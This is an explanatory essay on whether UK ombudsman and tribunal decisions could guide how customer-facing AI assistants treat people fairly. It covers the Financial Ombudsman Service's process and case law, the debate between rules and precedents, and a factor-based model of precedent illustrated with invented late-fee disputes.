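# Ombudsman and Tribunal Decisions as a Source of Fair-Dealing Norms for AI

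## What are these decisions, and why might they help to guide AI?

An ombudsman is an independent body that decides complaints against businesses or public bodies. The process is usually free for the person complaining and less formal than a court. Tribunals are specialised bodies that settle disputes by applying law, for example on employment or benefits. Together, ombudsmen and tribunals have published hundreds of thousands of decisions with reasons. Many concern situations that no rule settled, where the business kept to its contract but the customer says it still behaved unfairly.

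Banks, insurers and shops now use AI models to answer customers, and the companies that build these models have to work out in advance what a model should do when the contract and the rulebook give no answer. Ombudsman and tribunal decisions might help because each one records what an independent person thought fair in a real dispute, after hearing both sides, and gives the reasons.

One very large collection comes from the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which Parliament set up under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 to settle disputes between financial firms and their customers. Its *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026) records 214,872 new cases and 224,261 resolved ones.

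### Ombudsmen, tribunals and courts

The first British ombudsmen appeared in the public sector in the 1960s and 1970s, where they investigated maladministration by officials and recommended remedies. Gill and Hirst (2016), in *Defining Consumer Ombudsmen*, trace how the idea moved into the private sector in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly through voluntary schemes. The new consumer ombudsmen could bind a business to their decision. They could also ask whether the business had treated the customer properly, whereas the earlier public-sector ombudsmen had looked mainly at whether officials had followed a proper process. ANZOA, the association of ombudsmen in Australia and New Zealand, attributes the growth of ombudsmen to the cost and delay of going to court and the difficulty courts have in spotting systemic problems.

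In a court, each side presents its own case and questions the other's witnesses, and a judge applies the law. Higher courts' rulings bind later judges. A tribunal is usually cheaper and less formal, and many people appear without a lawyer, but it still applies the law, and the losing side can generally appeal on a legal point. An ombudsman's staff gather the facts themselves, mostly in writing or by telephone, and hearings are rare. An ombudsman starts from the law but may go beyond it. The Financial Ombudsman Service, for example, decides cases by what its ombudsman thinks is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances, which may not be what a court would have ordered.

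Tribunal judgments mostly show how the law applies to a set of facts. Ombudsman decisions are of particular interest because they can also include findings that a firm acted lawfully but still treated somebody unfairly, and an AI system that deals with customers needs guidance on such cases. Parliament may soon narrow the discretion to make these findings. A bill that would do so was before the House of Commons on 27 November 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026).

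### From complaint to final decision

A customer has to complain to the business first. The business normally has eight weeks to give its final response, according to Walker's consumer guide, *Financial Ombudsman*. If the customer dislikes the response, or the eight weeks run out, they can take the complaint to the ombudsman service for free and without a lawyer.

An investigator then asks both sides for their accounts and documents. The firm has 14 days at the start of this stage to make a fresh offer, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Our process*. If the complaint is not settled, the investigator writes an assessment of what probably happened, whether the complaint should succeed, and what the firm should do. The service aims to give this answer within 90 days, though complex cases take longer. Most cases end here because both sides accept the investigator's view.

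If either side rejects the investigator's view, the case goes to an individual ombudsman. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *How we resolve complaints*, the ombudsman looks at the whole file afresh. An ombudsman who expects to disagree with the investigator first sends both sides a provisional decision and invites comments. The process ends with a final decision, a written ruling that gives reasons.

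Such reversals were the exception in 2010/11. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *publishing ombudsman decisions* (2011) reports that ombudsmen that year reached the same basic conclusion as the first-stage handler in more than eight out of ten cases. Consumers requested 62% of those final decisions and firms requested the other 38%.

Only the customer can choose whether to accept the final decision. If the customer accepts it by the deadline, the firm must comply. If the customer rejects it or does not reply, the firm usually does not have to do anything, and the customer may still be able to sue. Neither side can appeal. A court can review the decision, but the judge will usually ask whether it was rational and whether the process was fair, and will not decide the dispute again.

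Some of this is changing in minor ways. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026) set 1 October 2026 as the start date for wider powers to dismiss a complaint without ruling on it. It also announced pilots of a check on whether a complaint is ready to investigate, starting with fraud and scam cases.

### The published record

The service publishes only final decisions, so investigators' assessments, which settle most complaints, stay private. *Part XVI The Ombudsman Scheme* of the 2000 Act requires the service to publish every final decision unless the ombudsman who made it thinks publication inappropriate. The published text may not identify the complainant without that person's agreement, but the firm has no such protection.

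The duty took effect in April 2013, and the Financial Ombudsman Service chose not to add earlier decisions, as Miller reported at the time in *FOS to name complained about firms from the summer*. In *FOS lists details of 1,250 complaints as service goes live*, Reichman counted 1,253 decisions when the database opened. An unfiltered search of the database returned 380,824 results when the newest entry was dated 24 September 2025, and 400,694 when the newest entry was dated 7 April 2026.

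That growth of about 37,000 a year, compared with some 224,000 resolved cases a year, suggests that roughly one case in six now ends in a published decision. In 2010/11, the service reported that one in nine ended in a final decision. The estimate is rough because publication lags behind the decision and the number of search results may not match the number of decisions. The public record therefore covers only a minority of complaints, those that somebody refused to settle.

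Each entry in the database gives the decision's date and length, the firm's name, the product type, and whether the ombudsman upheld the complaint (decided it in the complainant's favour). Complainants appear as "Mr D" or "Ms P", and a small company may be identified only by a letter. The text normally opens with "The complaint", a sentence or two on what the customer is unhappy about, followed by "What happened", which gives the background. The ombudsman's reasons come next, then the ruling and any compensation or other remedy. Most decisions are short. Of the ten newest on the April 2026 listing, nine ran to six pages or fewer and one to 22. Their subjects vary widely. The ombudsman rejected one customer's complaint about his bank's use of emojis and a delayed payment, and upheld another's complaint that Halifax had not recorded or acted on what he told it about his vulnerabilities.

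The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Decisions and case studies* states that past decisions are "not precedents" and that each case is decided on its own facts. But firms may not ignore them. Firms were already expected under regulatory guidance in 2011 to analyse past ombudsman decisions, and the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told a review of public-sector ombudsmen that firms have a regulatory obligation to learn appropriate lessons from its casework. A bank's human complaint handlers are therefore already supposed to learn from these cases, which raises the question of whether the bank's AI assistant could do the same.

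Other ombudsmen and tribunals publish comparable records. The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman (CIFO) publishes searchable decisions that withhold complainants' identities but name the firm if the complaint arrived in 2018 or later. Ireland's Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman labels its decisions in more detail. Its *Repayment Mortgage Decision Reference 2025-0226* (2025), for example, has tags for the sector, the product, the outcome ("substantially upheld") and the conduct complained of, including poor communication and the handling of arrears. Great Britain's employment tribunals also publish their judgments online.

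### How developers guide models today

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. This gives it broad knowledge but no consistent way of treating people, so developers train it further.

One common method of guiding AI uses human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then uses its scores to train the main model to give answers that people would prefer. The method works well for tone and helpfulness. It is less suited to disputes, since a rater typically sees a short exchange, without evidence from both sides, and records a preference, often without giving reasons.

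Developers also write specifications, which are documents describing how they want a model to behave. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and reserves firm rules for some especially high-stakes matters. OpenAI's Model Spec serves a similar purpose for OpenAI's models and covers, among other things, whose instructions should prevail when a business and a user want different things. These documents have to cover tasks as different as writing poetry and preparing tax returns, so most of their guidance is general.

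An invented case shows how much that leaves open. A woman has a personal loan. Her husband dies, and in the weeks that follow she misses a monthly payment. The lender charges a late fee of £12. She writes to the lender's AI assistant, explains what happened and asks for the money back. The contract allows the fee. The assistant is able to refund it, and in the example no law, regulator's rule or company policy determines whether it should. (Real UK lenders do work under rules about customers in difficulty. The example sets them aside so that only the question of fairness remains.)

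Suppose the assistant's specification requires it to be honest, to care about the person it is talking to, and to respect the legitimate interests of the business that deploys it. Refunding the fee is consistent with all three requirements, but arguably so is a kind and truthful message explaining why the fee stands. The developer could add a rule that lenders should waive fees after a bereavement, but it might be unclear whether the rule covers the death of a cousin, a payment missed a year later, or a fourth missed payment in a row. Whoever writes the rule will not foresee every such case, and the assistant will still have to answer the customer.

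The Financial Ombudsman Service's database contains related disputes. In one from September 2025, the ombudsman upheld a widow's complaint that Santander had not made clear to her what she could do with savings inherited from her husband. The Halifax decision on vulnerability is also relevant. Neither is about a late fee, so a person or a model would have to work out which parts of the reasoning carry over.

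### Three possible uses

Developers could use the decisions to specify how an AI system should behave. A team might read the cases about bereaved customers, note what the ombudsmen gave weight to, and write guidance for the lender's assistant from that. Or it might keep the decisions whole and use retrieval, where software finds the ones closest to each customer's message and the model reads them before answering. Both are forms of case-based alignment, which means guiding an AI system with decided examples alongside or instead of general principles. A related research programme, legal alignment, draws on law more broadly for the same purpose.

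A second possibility is to train a model on the decisions. It would learn to produce the outcome and the reasons from the facts of each dispute, in the hope that it picks up a way of judging that extends to the widow's £12 even if no past case matches hers. It might instead learn something shallower, such as the house style or which kinds of complaint usually fail. People made the decisions, which counts in the record's favour. The Financial Ombudsman Service has given all its staff an AI chatbot for everyday work, but says it is testing AI for efficiency and not using it to decide cases.

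Testers could also use the decisions to evaluate a trained model. They would show the model the facts of a case, withhold the outcome, and compare its answer with the ombudsman's. This would measure whether the model can judge a dispute. But a model might correctly predict that an ombudsman would criticise a refusal and still refuse when acting for the firm, so testers would need to put it in the firm's position to find out whether it would treat the customer well.

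All three uses have to allow for the fact that an ombudsman reviews a finished dispute with papers from both sides, while the lender's assistant has to reply immediately with only the customer's message and the account record. The outcomes also give less guidance than they seem to. An ombudsman who does not uphold a complaint about a late fee has found the firm's refusal to refund it acceptable, but a refund might have been acceptable too, or even better.

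These are proposals, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether any developer has adopted one, because the leading companies do not publish full lists of their training documents or internal tests. The database is on the open web, so some models may well have been trained on parts of it, but that is very different from a developer deliberately choosing the decisions as a standard of fair dealing.

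## How does an ombudsman decide what is fair when no rule settles the case?

Section 228 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires an ombudsman to decide a complaint by what is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case", and leaves that judgement to "the opinion of the ombudsman". Ombudsmen made the decisions now in the database under this wording. A bill before Parliament would narrow it.

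Rule DISP 3.6.4R in the handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, requires an ombudsman to consider the relevant law, any relevant codes of practice, and the relevant rules, guidance and standards that regulators issue. Where appropriate, the ombudsman must also consider what they see as good industry practice at the time of the events. The rule does not rank these items, and the ombudsman does not have to follow them.

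Good industry practice leaves much room for judgement, partly because it can differ from what most firms were doing. In *Berkeley Burke Sipp Administration Ltd v Financial Ombudsman Service Limited*, a High Court judgment about a pension provider, Jacobs (2018) quotes an ombudsman who distinguished good practice from common practice. A firm cannot defend itself merely by showing that its competitors did the same.

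Disputes also rarely lack a standard altogether. Alongside its detailed rules, the FCA's handbook contains the Principles for Businesses, a short set of broad duties that apply even where no detailed rule does. Principle 2 requires a firm to act with due skill, care and diligence. Principle 6 requires it to pay due regard to its customers' interests and treat them fairly. In the invented case of the widow's £12 late fee, an ombudsman would start from a duty of this kind and then have to work out what it required of the lender.

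### A decision taken apart

On 29 April 2024 an ombudsman, Mr Kuku, upheld a complaint by a married couple, the Booths, against the financial planning firm Wills & Trust. The firm went to court, and Squires (2026), in *Wills & Trust Independent Financial Planning Limited v Financial Ombudsman Service Limited*, sets out the ombudsman's decision in detail. Part of the decision concerned whether a firm must warn its clients before the company managing their money changes its owners or the clients it serves. No specific rule answered that question.

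In 2017 the Booths invested about £1.3 million through Wills & Trust. They trusted its founder and wanted his firm to manage their money actively. In July 2018 he recommended moving their investments to a new company, Trust DFM, which could buy and sell without asking for their approval each time. He told them that the same staff and shareholders owned both companies, that the existing investment committee would stay in charge, and that he could find only two downsides, both slight. The Booths agreed to the move. In 2020 or 2021 Trust DFM decided to take on other advisers' clients, and in April 2022 outsiders acquired 5.8% of its voting shares. The Booths learned about the new clients in April 2022 and the new shareholders in July 2023, both times from letters about a complaint they had made over losses and poor communication.

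The ombudsman then relied on the Principles, and on a general rule that a firm must act honestly, fairly and professionally in its client's best interests, rather than on two more detailed FCA rules. One of these requires a firm's communications to be fair, clear and not misleading, but both sides later agreed that it did not apply. The other lists the information that portfolio managers must give their clients, and Wills & Trust had not breached it.

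The ombudsman based the firm's duty on what the Booths had relied on. They had accepted the move in 2018 because Wills & Trust owned the new company, so a change of ownership mattered to them, and they needed to hear about it in time to decide whether to stay. The firm should have given them "prior notice when this became liable to change".

The fair-dealing norm here, put generally, is that a firm that wins a customer's agreement by describing an arrangement should tell the customer before the description stops being true. The Principles do not spell this out, and the ombudsman did not state it in general terms, so anyone turning the decision into guidance has to generalise from it and choose how many of its facts to include. Perhaps the duty arose only because the founder had emphasised the ownership, or because the Booths had placed so much trust in one man. A single decision cannot settle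 that, though others with slightly different facts might.

The ombudsman upheld the complaint partly because of the lack of notice. He also found that Trust DFM had controlled the portfolio independently from the start, contrary to what the Booths had been led to believe, and that they would probably have left the firm in 2018 if they had known. Some of these findings rested on inference. A contract from June 2020 set out the relationship between the two companies. The ombudsman asked Wills & Trust when those terms had begun, received no evidence of a date, and concluded that they had applied since 2018.

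He awarded £750 for distress and inconvenience, plus compensation for financial loss up to £170,000. The firm was to pay the difference between the portfolio's value on the day of payment and its value had it followed a benchmark index since 1 September 2018.

An investigator at the service had rejected the same complaint in November 2022. She took it to be about investment performance, a delayed transfer between platforms, and the firm's communication, and did not treat the relationship with Trust DFM as part of it. The outcomes differed largely because the two people read the complaint differently.

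### How far an ombudsman may go beyond the law

In court, Wills & Trust argued that an ombudsman who finds that a firm broke no specific rule must explain why it is still liable. The argument goes back to a dispute over a firm called Heather Moor & Edgecomb, which in 1999 advised a Mr Lodge to leave the British Airways pension scheme and take out a personal pension. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Mr Lodge was 55, with a much younger wife and two young children, and the advice did not take account of all his circumstances. An ombudsman upheld his complaint and ordered the adviser to pay his loss up to £100,000. The adviser argued that the ombudsman should have applied English law, as a court would.

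The Court of Appeal disagreed. New Law Journal's *R (Heather Moor & Edgecomb Ltd) v Financial Ombudsman Service* (2008) reports the main judgment, in which Lord Justice Stanley Burnton held that section 228 does not oblige an ombudsman to follow the common law, the law made by judges' rulings. An ombudsman may depart from the law but must say so and explain why. The judge thought this predictable enough for firms, because those that comply with the relevant law, rules, codes and good practice can expect not to be liable unless there is "some exceptional factor".

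A later case, *Aviva Life & Pensions (UK) Ltd v McCulloch & Anor* (Jay, 2017), showed how much that exception might cover. Mr McCulloch applied for £500,000 of life insurance in November 2013 without telling Aviva that his doctor had referred him to a psychiatrist and arranged a brain scan. He had a form of dementia that had left him with little insight into his own condition, and doctors diagnosed it 15 days after he applied. When his family claimed on the policy, Aviva cancelled it because of what he had left out.

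The law favoured Aviva. Under a 2012 Act, an insurer can cancel a policy if the customer carelessly gave wrong information and the insurer would have refused cover had it known the truth. The standard of care is that of a reasonable consumer, and a customer's particular circumstances count only if the insurer knew or ought to have known of them. Aviva did not know about the illness. The regulator's guidance and the industry's code also supported Aviva, and Jay accepted that it would have won in an ordinary court. The ombudsman still told Aviva to reinstate the policy, because she did not think Mr McCulloch could have been expected to disclose what a reasonable person would.

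The Financial Ombudsman Service conceded that its ombudsman had not given adequate reasons for upholding a complaint against Aviva, so the judge, Jay, quashed her decision. Aviva also wanted him to rule that no rational ombudsman could have upheld the complaint, but he refused. Although Aviva had followed the law, guidance and accepted practice, an ombudsman could still find that it had not acted fairly, provided she gave careful reasons.

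Jay saw considerable force in the insurer's case. Insurance covers risks, and Mr McCulloch was already certain to die of his illness. Fairness also had to take account of the insurer's commercial interests. Before the 2012 Act, the Law Commission had considered a test that would have allowed for a customer's own limitations, but it was left out of the Act. Jay wondered what could rationally remain of that policy. "Who, or what, defines the contours and content of fairness and reasonableness?" he asked, while accepting that he had to follow Parliament and the Court of Appeal.

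The result makes outcomes harder for firms to predict than the 2008 judgment suggested, because the exceptional factor could be something about the customer that the firm had no way of knowing. But this is also the sort of case where an ombudsman's decision might contain a fair-dealing norm that the statute does not.

In 2024 the Court of Appeal somewhat lightened ombudsmen's duty to give reasons. The case concerned Options, a pension operator that carried out customers' investment instructions without giving advice (Brick Court Chambers, 2024). The court confirmed that ombudsmen may use both legal and non-legal standards (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer), and that their reasons must be clear enough for others to scrutinise. They do not have to list every legal duty and justify going beyond each one, but they need criteria that can be explained. They may not decide "by the length of his foot",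 an old jibe about judges whose ideas of fairness differed.

### Duties that no specific rule spells out

The ombudsman in Mr McCulloch's case went against a clear legal rule. Perhaps more often, no detailed rule covers the case and the ombudsman has only the broad Principles to work with, as in the Berkeley Burke case. That case began with Wayne Charlton, a gardener who in 2011 moved his pension into a self-invested personal pension, in which the customer chooses the investments. He put £24,195 into a scheme to grow jatropha trees in Cambodia. The scheme was a fraud; the promoters had no title to the land, and three of their directors later went to prison. Some 616 people had invested about £12.25 million in it through pensions that Berkeley Burke ran.

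Berkeley Burke only administered the pensions. The FCA's detailed rules on checking whether an investment suits a client did not apply to it, and Mr Charlton had signed forms saying he understood the risk and had received no advice from the firm. The ombudsman, Colin Brown, upheld his complaint anyway. In his view, Principles 2 and 6 meant the firm should have checked that the investment was genuine, and that its assets were real and secure, before accepting it into a pension. The risk warnings did not help the firm, because it should have rejected the investment before Mr Charlton had to consider them.

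Berkeley Burke argued that the ombudsman had invented a duty. The regulator has to consult before it makes a rule, the firm said, so an ombudsman should not be able to create one while deciding a complaint. The firm also relied on an FCA rule about following a client's specific instructions. Jacobs rejected both arguments, holding that the ombudsman had applied existing Principles to the facts rather than made a new rule, and that the rule on instructions concerned how a firm carries out an order once it has accepted it. Jacobs followed a 2011 judgment in a case brought by the banks' trade association, which had described the Principles as ever-present and the specific rules as applications of them.

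Firms can therefore comply with every detailed rule and still lose. Jacobs did not accept that the duty was unexpected, because the ombudsman had found that good industry practice at the time already included such checks. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the test relies on the ombudsman's own opinion of good practice, and that opinion then served as evidence that the firm should have known what to do. Berkeley Burke did not have permission to challenge the finding on good practice. The ombudsman also drew on documents that the regulator issued between 2012 and 2014, after Mr Charlton had invested. He said that this was not hindsight, because the documents only illustrated what the Principles already required. Even so, a published decision may make a standard look clearer than it was when the firm had to act.

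By the time Wills & Trust reached the High Court, the law was largely against it. Squires held that the Principles and the best-interests rule were explicable criteria and that the ombudsman had explained how the firm fell short of them. He did not say that the ombudsman was right, and he noted that another ombudsman might not have criticised the firm for failing to mention the changes at Trust DFM. The finding stood because a rational ombudsman could have made it. Firms therefore cannot be sure of the outcome in advance, and a decision can survive a court challenge even if most ombudsmen would not have reached it.

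Wills & Trust did win on the remedy. The Booths had moved to another adviser in October 2023, but their compensation depended on the value of their portfolio when the firm paid. Squires tested the method with invented figures. Suppose clients invest £100,000, which grows to £125,000 by the time they leave the firm. Had it matched the benchmark, it would have reached £150,000, so they have lost £25,000. The benchmark then rises by another 50%, so a benchmark investment would now be worth £225,000. If the new adviser doubles the clients' money to £250,000, the formula gives them nothing, although they would have had £300,000 without the first firm's bad advice. If the new adviser loses everything, the first firm must pay £225,000.

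Squires held that this was irrational, because the amount depended on decisions that Wills & Trust did not control. One alternative was to take the £25,000 loss at the date the clients left and increase it in line with the benchmark, which gives £37,500. Squires's ruling left the ombudsman's finding about fair treatment in place and rejected only his method of compensation. A developer who used the whole decision as a model answer would copy the faulty method along with the fairness norm.

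### What earlier decisions count for

Firms should learn from past decisions, but the Financial Ombudsman Service does not require its ombudsmen to follow them. It says individual circumstances vary so much that the right outcome in one case may not be right in another.

The courts expect some consistency. In the Heather Moor case, Stanley Burnton said that the common law requires decision-makers to treat like cases alike, and that an ombudsman's unreasoned and unjustified failure to do so would be a ground for judicial review. The New Law Journal reports that Lord Justice Rix thought publishing the decisions and the principles behind them could help. In the Aviva case, Jay similarly said that the ombudsman's broad powers did not remove the need for consistency, and that the service might have to explain whether it was applying a general policy on innocent mistakes or making an exception.

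But this duty has limits. Berkeley Burke pointed to three decisions between 2014 and 2016 in which the separate Pensions Ombudsman had rejected similar complaints. Jacobs held that Mr Charlton's ombudsman did not have to follow them, because the two schemes work under different statutes. A similar pension complaint could therefore succeed with one ombudsman and fail with the other. Jacobs also cited a House of Lords case about compensation for three people wrongly convicted of the same murder. Two of them had received significantly less than the third, whose claim a different assessor had handled. The Lords let the difference stand. Lord Carswell said that consistency was only one facet of justice and might have to yield to a proper result in the particular case.

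In practice, past decisions seem to influence ombudsmen more than their formal status suggests. When Aviva referred Mr McCulloch's ombudsman to an earlier final decision on the same issue, she said that she had considered it but that his illness called for special consideration. A judge would distinguish a precedent in much the same way. In a complaint about payment protection insurance, which lenders sold alongside loans, another ombudsman referred to example decisions that the service had published to show its general approach. The ombudsman took that approach into account and saw no need to repeat it in much detail.

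The law firm White & Case (2021) concluded that decisions can set a precedent in practice, because firms must apply their lessons to future complaints. An earlier decision is probably best understood as a reason to decide similar cases the same way. Other reasons can outweigh it, but a later ombudsman who departs from it should be ready to explain why. An AI system that retrieved past cases could treat them similarly, looking for a relevant difference before departing from the decision in a closely matching case.

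### Comparisons with Australia and with tribunals

The Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which handles similar disputes, makes this use of past cases explicit. For most complaints, its rules tell the decision-maker to do what he or she considers fair in all the circumstances, having regard to legal principles, industry codes and guidance, good industry practice, and previous relevant determinations by the authority or its predecessors. Those determinations do not bind the decision-maker. The test is otherwise close to the British one, but DISP 3.6.4R does not mention past decisions at all. (Complaints about superannuation, Australia's main system of retirement saving, come under a separate statutory test.)

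Tribunals have less freedom than the ombudsman. Cripps' *Financial Ombudsman Service v Common Law* (2021) explains that precedent binds English judges but not the ombudsman. In the Heather Moor case, Stanley Burnton said that a court can quash a tribunal's decision if the tribunal gets the law wrong, but that Parliament would have had no reason to mention the ombudsman's opinion if it had wanted the ombudsman to decide according to the law.

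Employment tribunals do sometimes have to decide what is fair, most obviously in unfair dismissal claims. But higher courts have told them to ask whether the dismissal was within the range of reasonable responses open to an employer, and not to substitute their own view of what the employer should have done. An ombudsman does form their own view. Jay held that Mr McCulloch's ombudsman was right to make her own assessment of Aviva's decision and not merely to check whether it was rational. A tribunal that finds a dismissal fair may therefore mean only that a reasonable employer could have done the same, while an ombudsman who calls a firm's conduct fair is giving a personal judgement of it. A developer who combined tribunal and ombudsman decisions would need to label them differently.

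## Do past cases guide conduct better than written rules?

A lender that wants its AI assistant to deal fairly with late fees could give it a codified rule, a general standard written in advance, such as refunding the fee if a close relative of the customer died in the past three months. Or the lender could give the assistant past decisions on late-fee complaints and tell it to treat new customers consistently with those. Legal philosophers have long argued over which approach guides judges better. The UK government and consumer groups are now having a similar argument, because the government wants the Financial Ombudsman Service to follow the regulator's written rules more closely.

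### What rules do well, and where they fail

A written rule lets people know how they will be treated before they act. Under the three-month rule, the widow could find out whether she would get her £12 back, and an auditor could check thousands of the assistant's answers by comparing two dates in each. The outcome also depends less on who is asking. A customer who writes movingly about a death gets the same refund as one who mentions it in half a sentence.

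In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that a precise rule costs more to write than a vague standard but less to apply each time. Rules therefore make most sense for situations that come up often and in much the same form. For example, a large lender may get thousands of requests to refund late fees every month, most of them probably routine.

Written rules are harder to apply to requests that are not routine. The Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is harder to say whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor, because whoever wrote it probably never thought about toys. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that rule-makers suffer from "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and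 they have not decided what they want to happen in the cases they did not foresee.

Suppose a customer's husband has been in a coma for ten weeks and she misses a payment. The three-month rule does not entitle her to a refund, but it does not require the assistant to refuse one either. Asking what the rule's author intended would not help if the author thought only about deaths. Hart believed that someone then has to make a fresh choice between the competing interests, and here that would be the assistant.

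A rule can also clearly cover a case and still produce a bad result. A customer whose father died 14 weeks ago gets no refund, while one who has missed payments for two years gets a refund because an estranged parent died last month. The lender could add exceptions, but each one makes the rule longer and harder to check.

### What cases do well, and where they fail

A decided case preserves details that a rule would leave out. The decision about the Booths' investments, for example, records what the founder told them about the new company, how much they relied on it, and how they eventually learned that it had changed. Someone in a similar situation can compare these details with their own and notice differences that a general rule would not cover.

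People can also agree on the answer to a case without agreeing why it is right. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called these "incompletely theorized agreements" in the 1990s. One person may think the widow should get her money back because a refund would relieve her distress at very little cost. Another may support the refund because they think she and the lender would have agreed to such an exception if they had discussed it when she took out the loan. This kind of agreement is attractive for AI developers, whose models serve people with very different moral views.

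The two people may not agree on the next case. If a customer forgot a payment because of a divorce, the first may see just as much distress, while the second may doubt that any lender would have agreed to that exception. Sunstein also pointed out that people often agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone supports treating customers fairly, and a specification that requires only this may be popular largely because it leaves the hard disputes unresolved.

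Hart thought examples shared the problem he saw in rules. He imagined a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy still has to work out whether it matters which hand his father used, or where he put the hat afterwards. Similarly, someone who knew only that the widow got a refund could not tell whether it depended on the death, her good payment record or the small size of the fee. Ombudsmen remove some of this uncertainty by explaining which facts mattered to them.

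Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, put more weight on principles. One of his examples was the 1889 New York case *Riggs v Palmer*, in which a young man had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit because nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin concluded that the law contains principles as well as rules, and that when the rules do not help, a judge must look for the principles that best explain and justify the earlier decisions. He was sceptical of analogies drawn without such principles, because any two cases are alike in some respects and a judge needs a principle to tell which similarities matter.

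Past decisions often fit more than one principle. Dworkin discussed an English case about a woman who learned at home that her family had been in a car crash, and who suffered severe shock when she saw them in hospital. Earlier courts had compensated people who saw an accident or reached the scene soon afterwards. Those decisions fitted both a narrow principle about being at the scene and a broad one about any shock that a careless driver could foresee. Dworkin thought that the judge should choose whichever was morally better. Judges with different moral views may choose differently, so a developer who borrowed this method would still have to decide whose judgement to use.

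The practical drawbacks of cases are more obvious. Nobody can read 400,000 decisions, and ombudsmen sometimes decide similar disputes differently. HM Treasury's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026) reports that some industry respondents called individual decisions their key tool for learning how to handle complaints better. A minority of respondents wanted to end the service's duty to publish them, because they found going through so many a burdensome and inefficient way to learn. Software can do much of the searching, but a lender that finds two conflicting decisions still has to choose between them.

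### Caputo's comparison of judges and AI models

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, applies this debate to AI. He starts from the claim that judging and AI alignment (getting AI models to act on human requests and values) have the same structure. A model responds to a new prompt by extending patterns it found in its training data, much as a judge decides a new case by finding patterns in earlier decisions and extending them. Caputo therefore treats training data as the model's equivalent of precedent and its answer as a kind of ruling.

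For both judges and language models, extending past examples may not be enough. When two readings of the precedents fit equally well, a judge turns to justice, policy or principle. A model's most likely continuation of a request for an anthrax recipe may be the recipe itself, so developers train it to give weight to values such as avoiding harm. Caputo argues that lawyers and AI researchers therefore face the same questions about whether anyone can specify in ordinary language how to act in new situations, how far the past should bind, and whose values should fill the gaps.

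Caputo pairs Dworkin's legal theory with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles. He pairs Sunstein's with case-based alignment. He wants developers to think harder about how cases and principles work together, but does not argue that cases should replace principles. He also suggests that lawyers could learn from what succeeds and fails in AI. Caputo first wrote the essay in spring 2024, when Claude's constitution was a list of principles. The January 2026 version emphasizes reasons, which arguably brings it closer to what Dworkin had in mind.

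Precedent and training data are less alike than they seem. A judge sometimes has to follow a decision she thinks is wrong because it came from a court with authority over her. A model picks up a pattern largely because it is common, so a thousand careless forum posts about late fees could influence it more than one careful decision by an ombudsman. The comparison works better when a developer selects decisions, gives them to the model and tells it how much weight they carry.

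Caputo also mentions *jurisprudence constante*, a doctrine from countries such as France. Courts there do not treat a single judgment as binding, but a long series of similar decisions acquires authority. This doctrine may suit ombudsman decisions better than the English system of precedent. Forty decisions that treat bereaved borrowers the same way would be good evidence of what the Financial Ombudsman Service considers fair, even though no single one is binding.

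### How one decision can constrain the next

Sunstein's critics wanted to know which similarities between two cases matter. Researchers in AI and law partly answer this by using the reason the decision-maker gave. In the 1980s they began to represent legal disputes as lists of factors, which are facts that count for one side. The philosopher John Horty later used factors to define how far a past decision binds a later one, and set out a version of the model with the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon in 2012.

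The decision-maker lists the factors favoring each side, decides who wins, and gives one or more of the winner's factors as the reason. The decision ranks that reason above all the loser's factors taken together, and so above any smaller selection of them. A later decision-maker may decide a new case either way, as long as the ranking their decision creates doesn't contradict an existing one.

The late-fee example shows what this allows and forbids. The four disputes in the table are invented. In each, the customer has recently lost a close relative, and the contract clearly allows the fee.

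| Dispute | Factors for the customer | Factors for the lender | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The son (past decision) | Bereavement, clean payment record | Contract term, reminder sent | Customer wins because of the bereavement |
| The widow (new case) | Bereavement, clean payment record | Contract term | Settled: customer wins |
| The brother (new case) | Bereavement | Contract term, two earlier refunds | Open |
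| The daughter (past decision) | Bereavement, clean payment record | Contract term, reminder sent | Lender wins because of the contract term and the reminder |

Suppose at first that the son's case is the only past decision. The ombudsman in that case ranked bereavement above the contract term and the reminder combined. The widow received no reminder, so the lender has only the contract term on its side. An ombudsman who rejected her complaint would have to rank that term above everything in her favour, including the bereavement, which would contradict the son's case. The precedent therefore settles her case, and she gets her £12.

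The brother has already had two late fees refunded since the death. Nobody has yet decided whether bereavement outweighs a contract term combined with earlier refunds, so an ombudsman may decide either way. But an ombudsman who finds for the lender must rely at least partly on the earlier refunds, because relying on the contract term alone would again contradict the son's case.

Whichever way the ombudsman decides, the new ranking joins the old one and constrains later decisions. If the lender wins, the son's case in effect gains an exception, so lenders should refund late fees after a bereavement unless they have already refunded earlier ones. Horty showed that his model gives the same results as an older account of precedent, in which later judges may narrow a rule by adding conditions as long as the narrower rule still fits the earlier outcomes. On this view, decisions gradually build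 a rule, and each exception comes from a real dispute.

The daughter's case has the same factors as the son's, but another ombudsman ranked the contract term and the reminder above the bereavement. The two decisions contradict each other, so the precedents support both sides in any future case with the same four factors. Horty's basic model assumes a record without contradictions. One way to extend it is to allow any decision that adds no new contradiction, and an ombudsman could then decide for either party.

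The contradiction does not affect the widow. The ombudsman in the daughter's case relied on the reminder as well as the contract term, and the widow did not get a reminder. Rejecting her complaint would still create a new conflict with the son's case. A developer with a few contradictory decisions therefore does not have to discard them all, and can work out which customers the contradiction affects.

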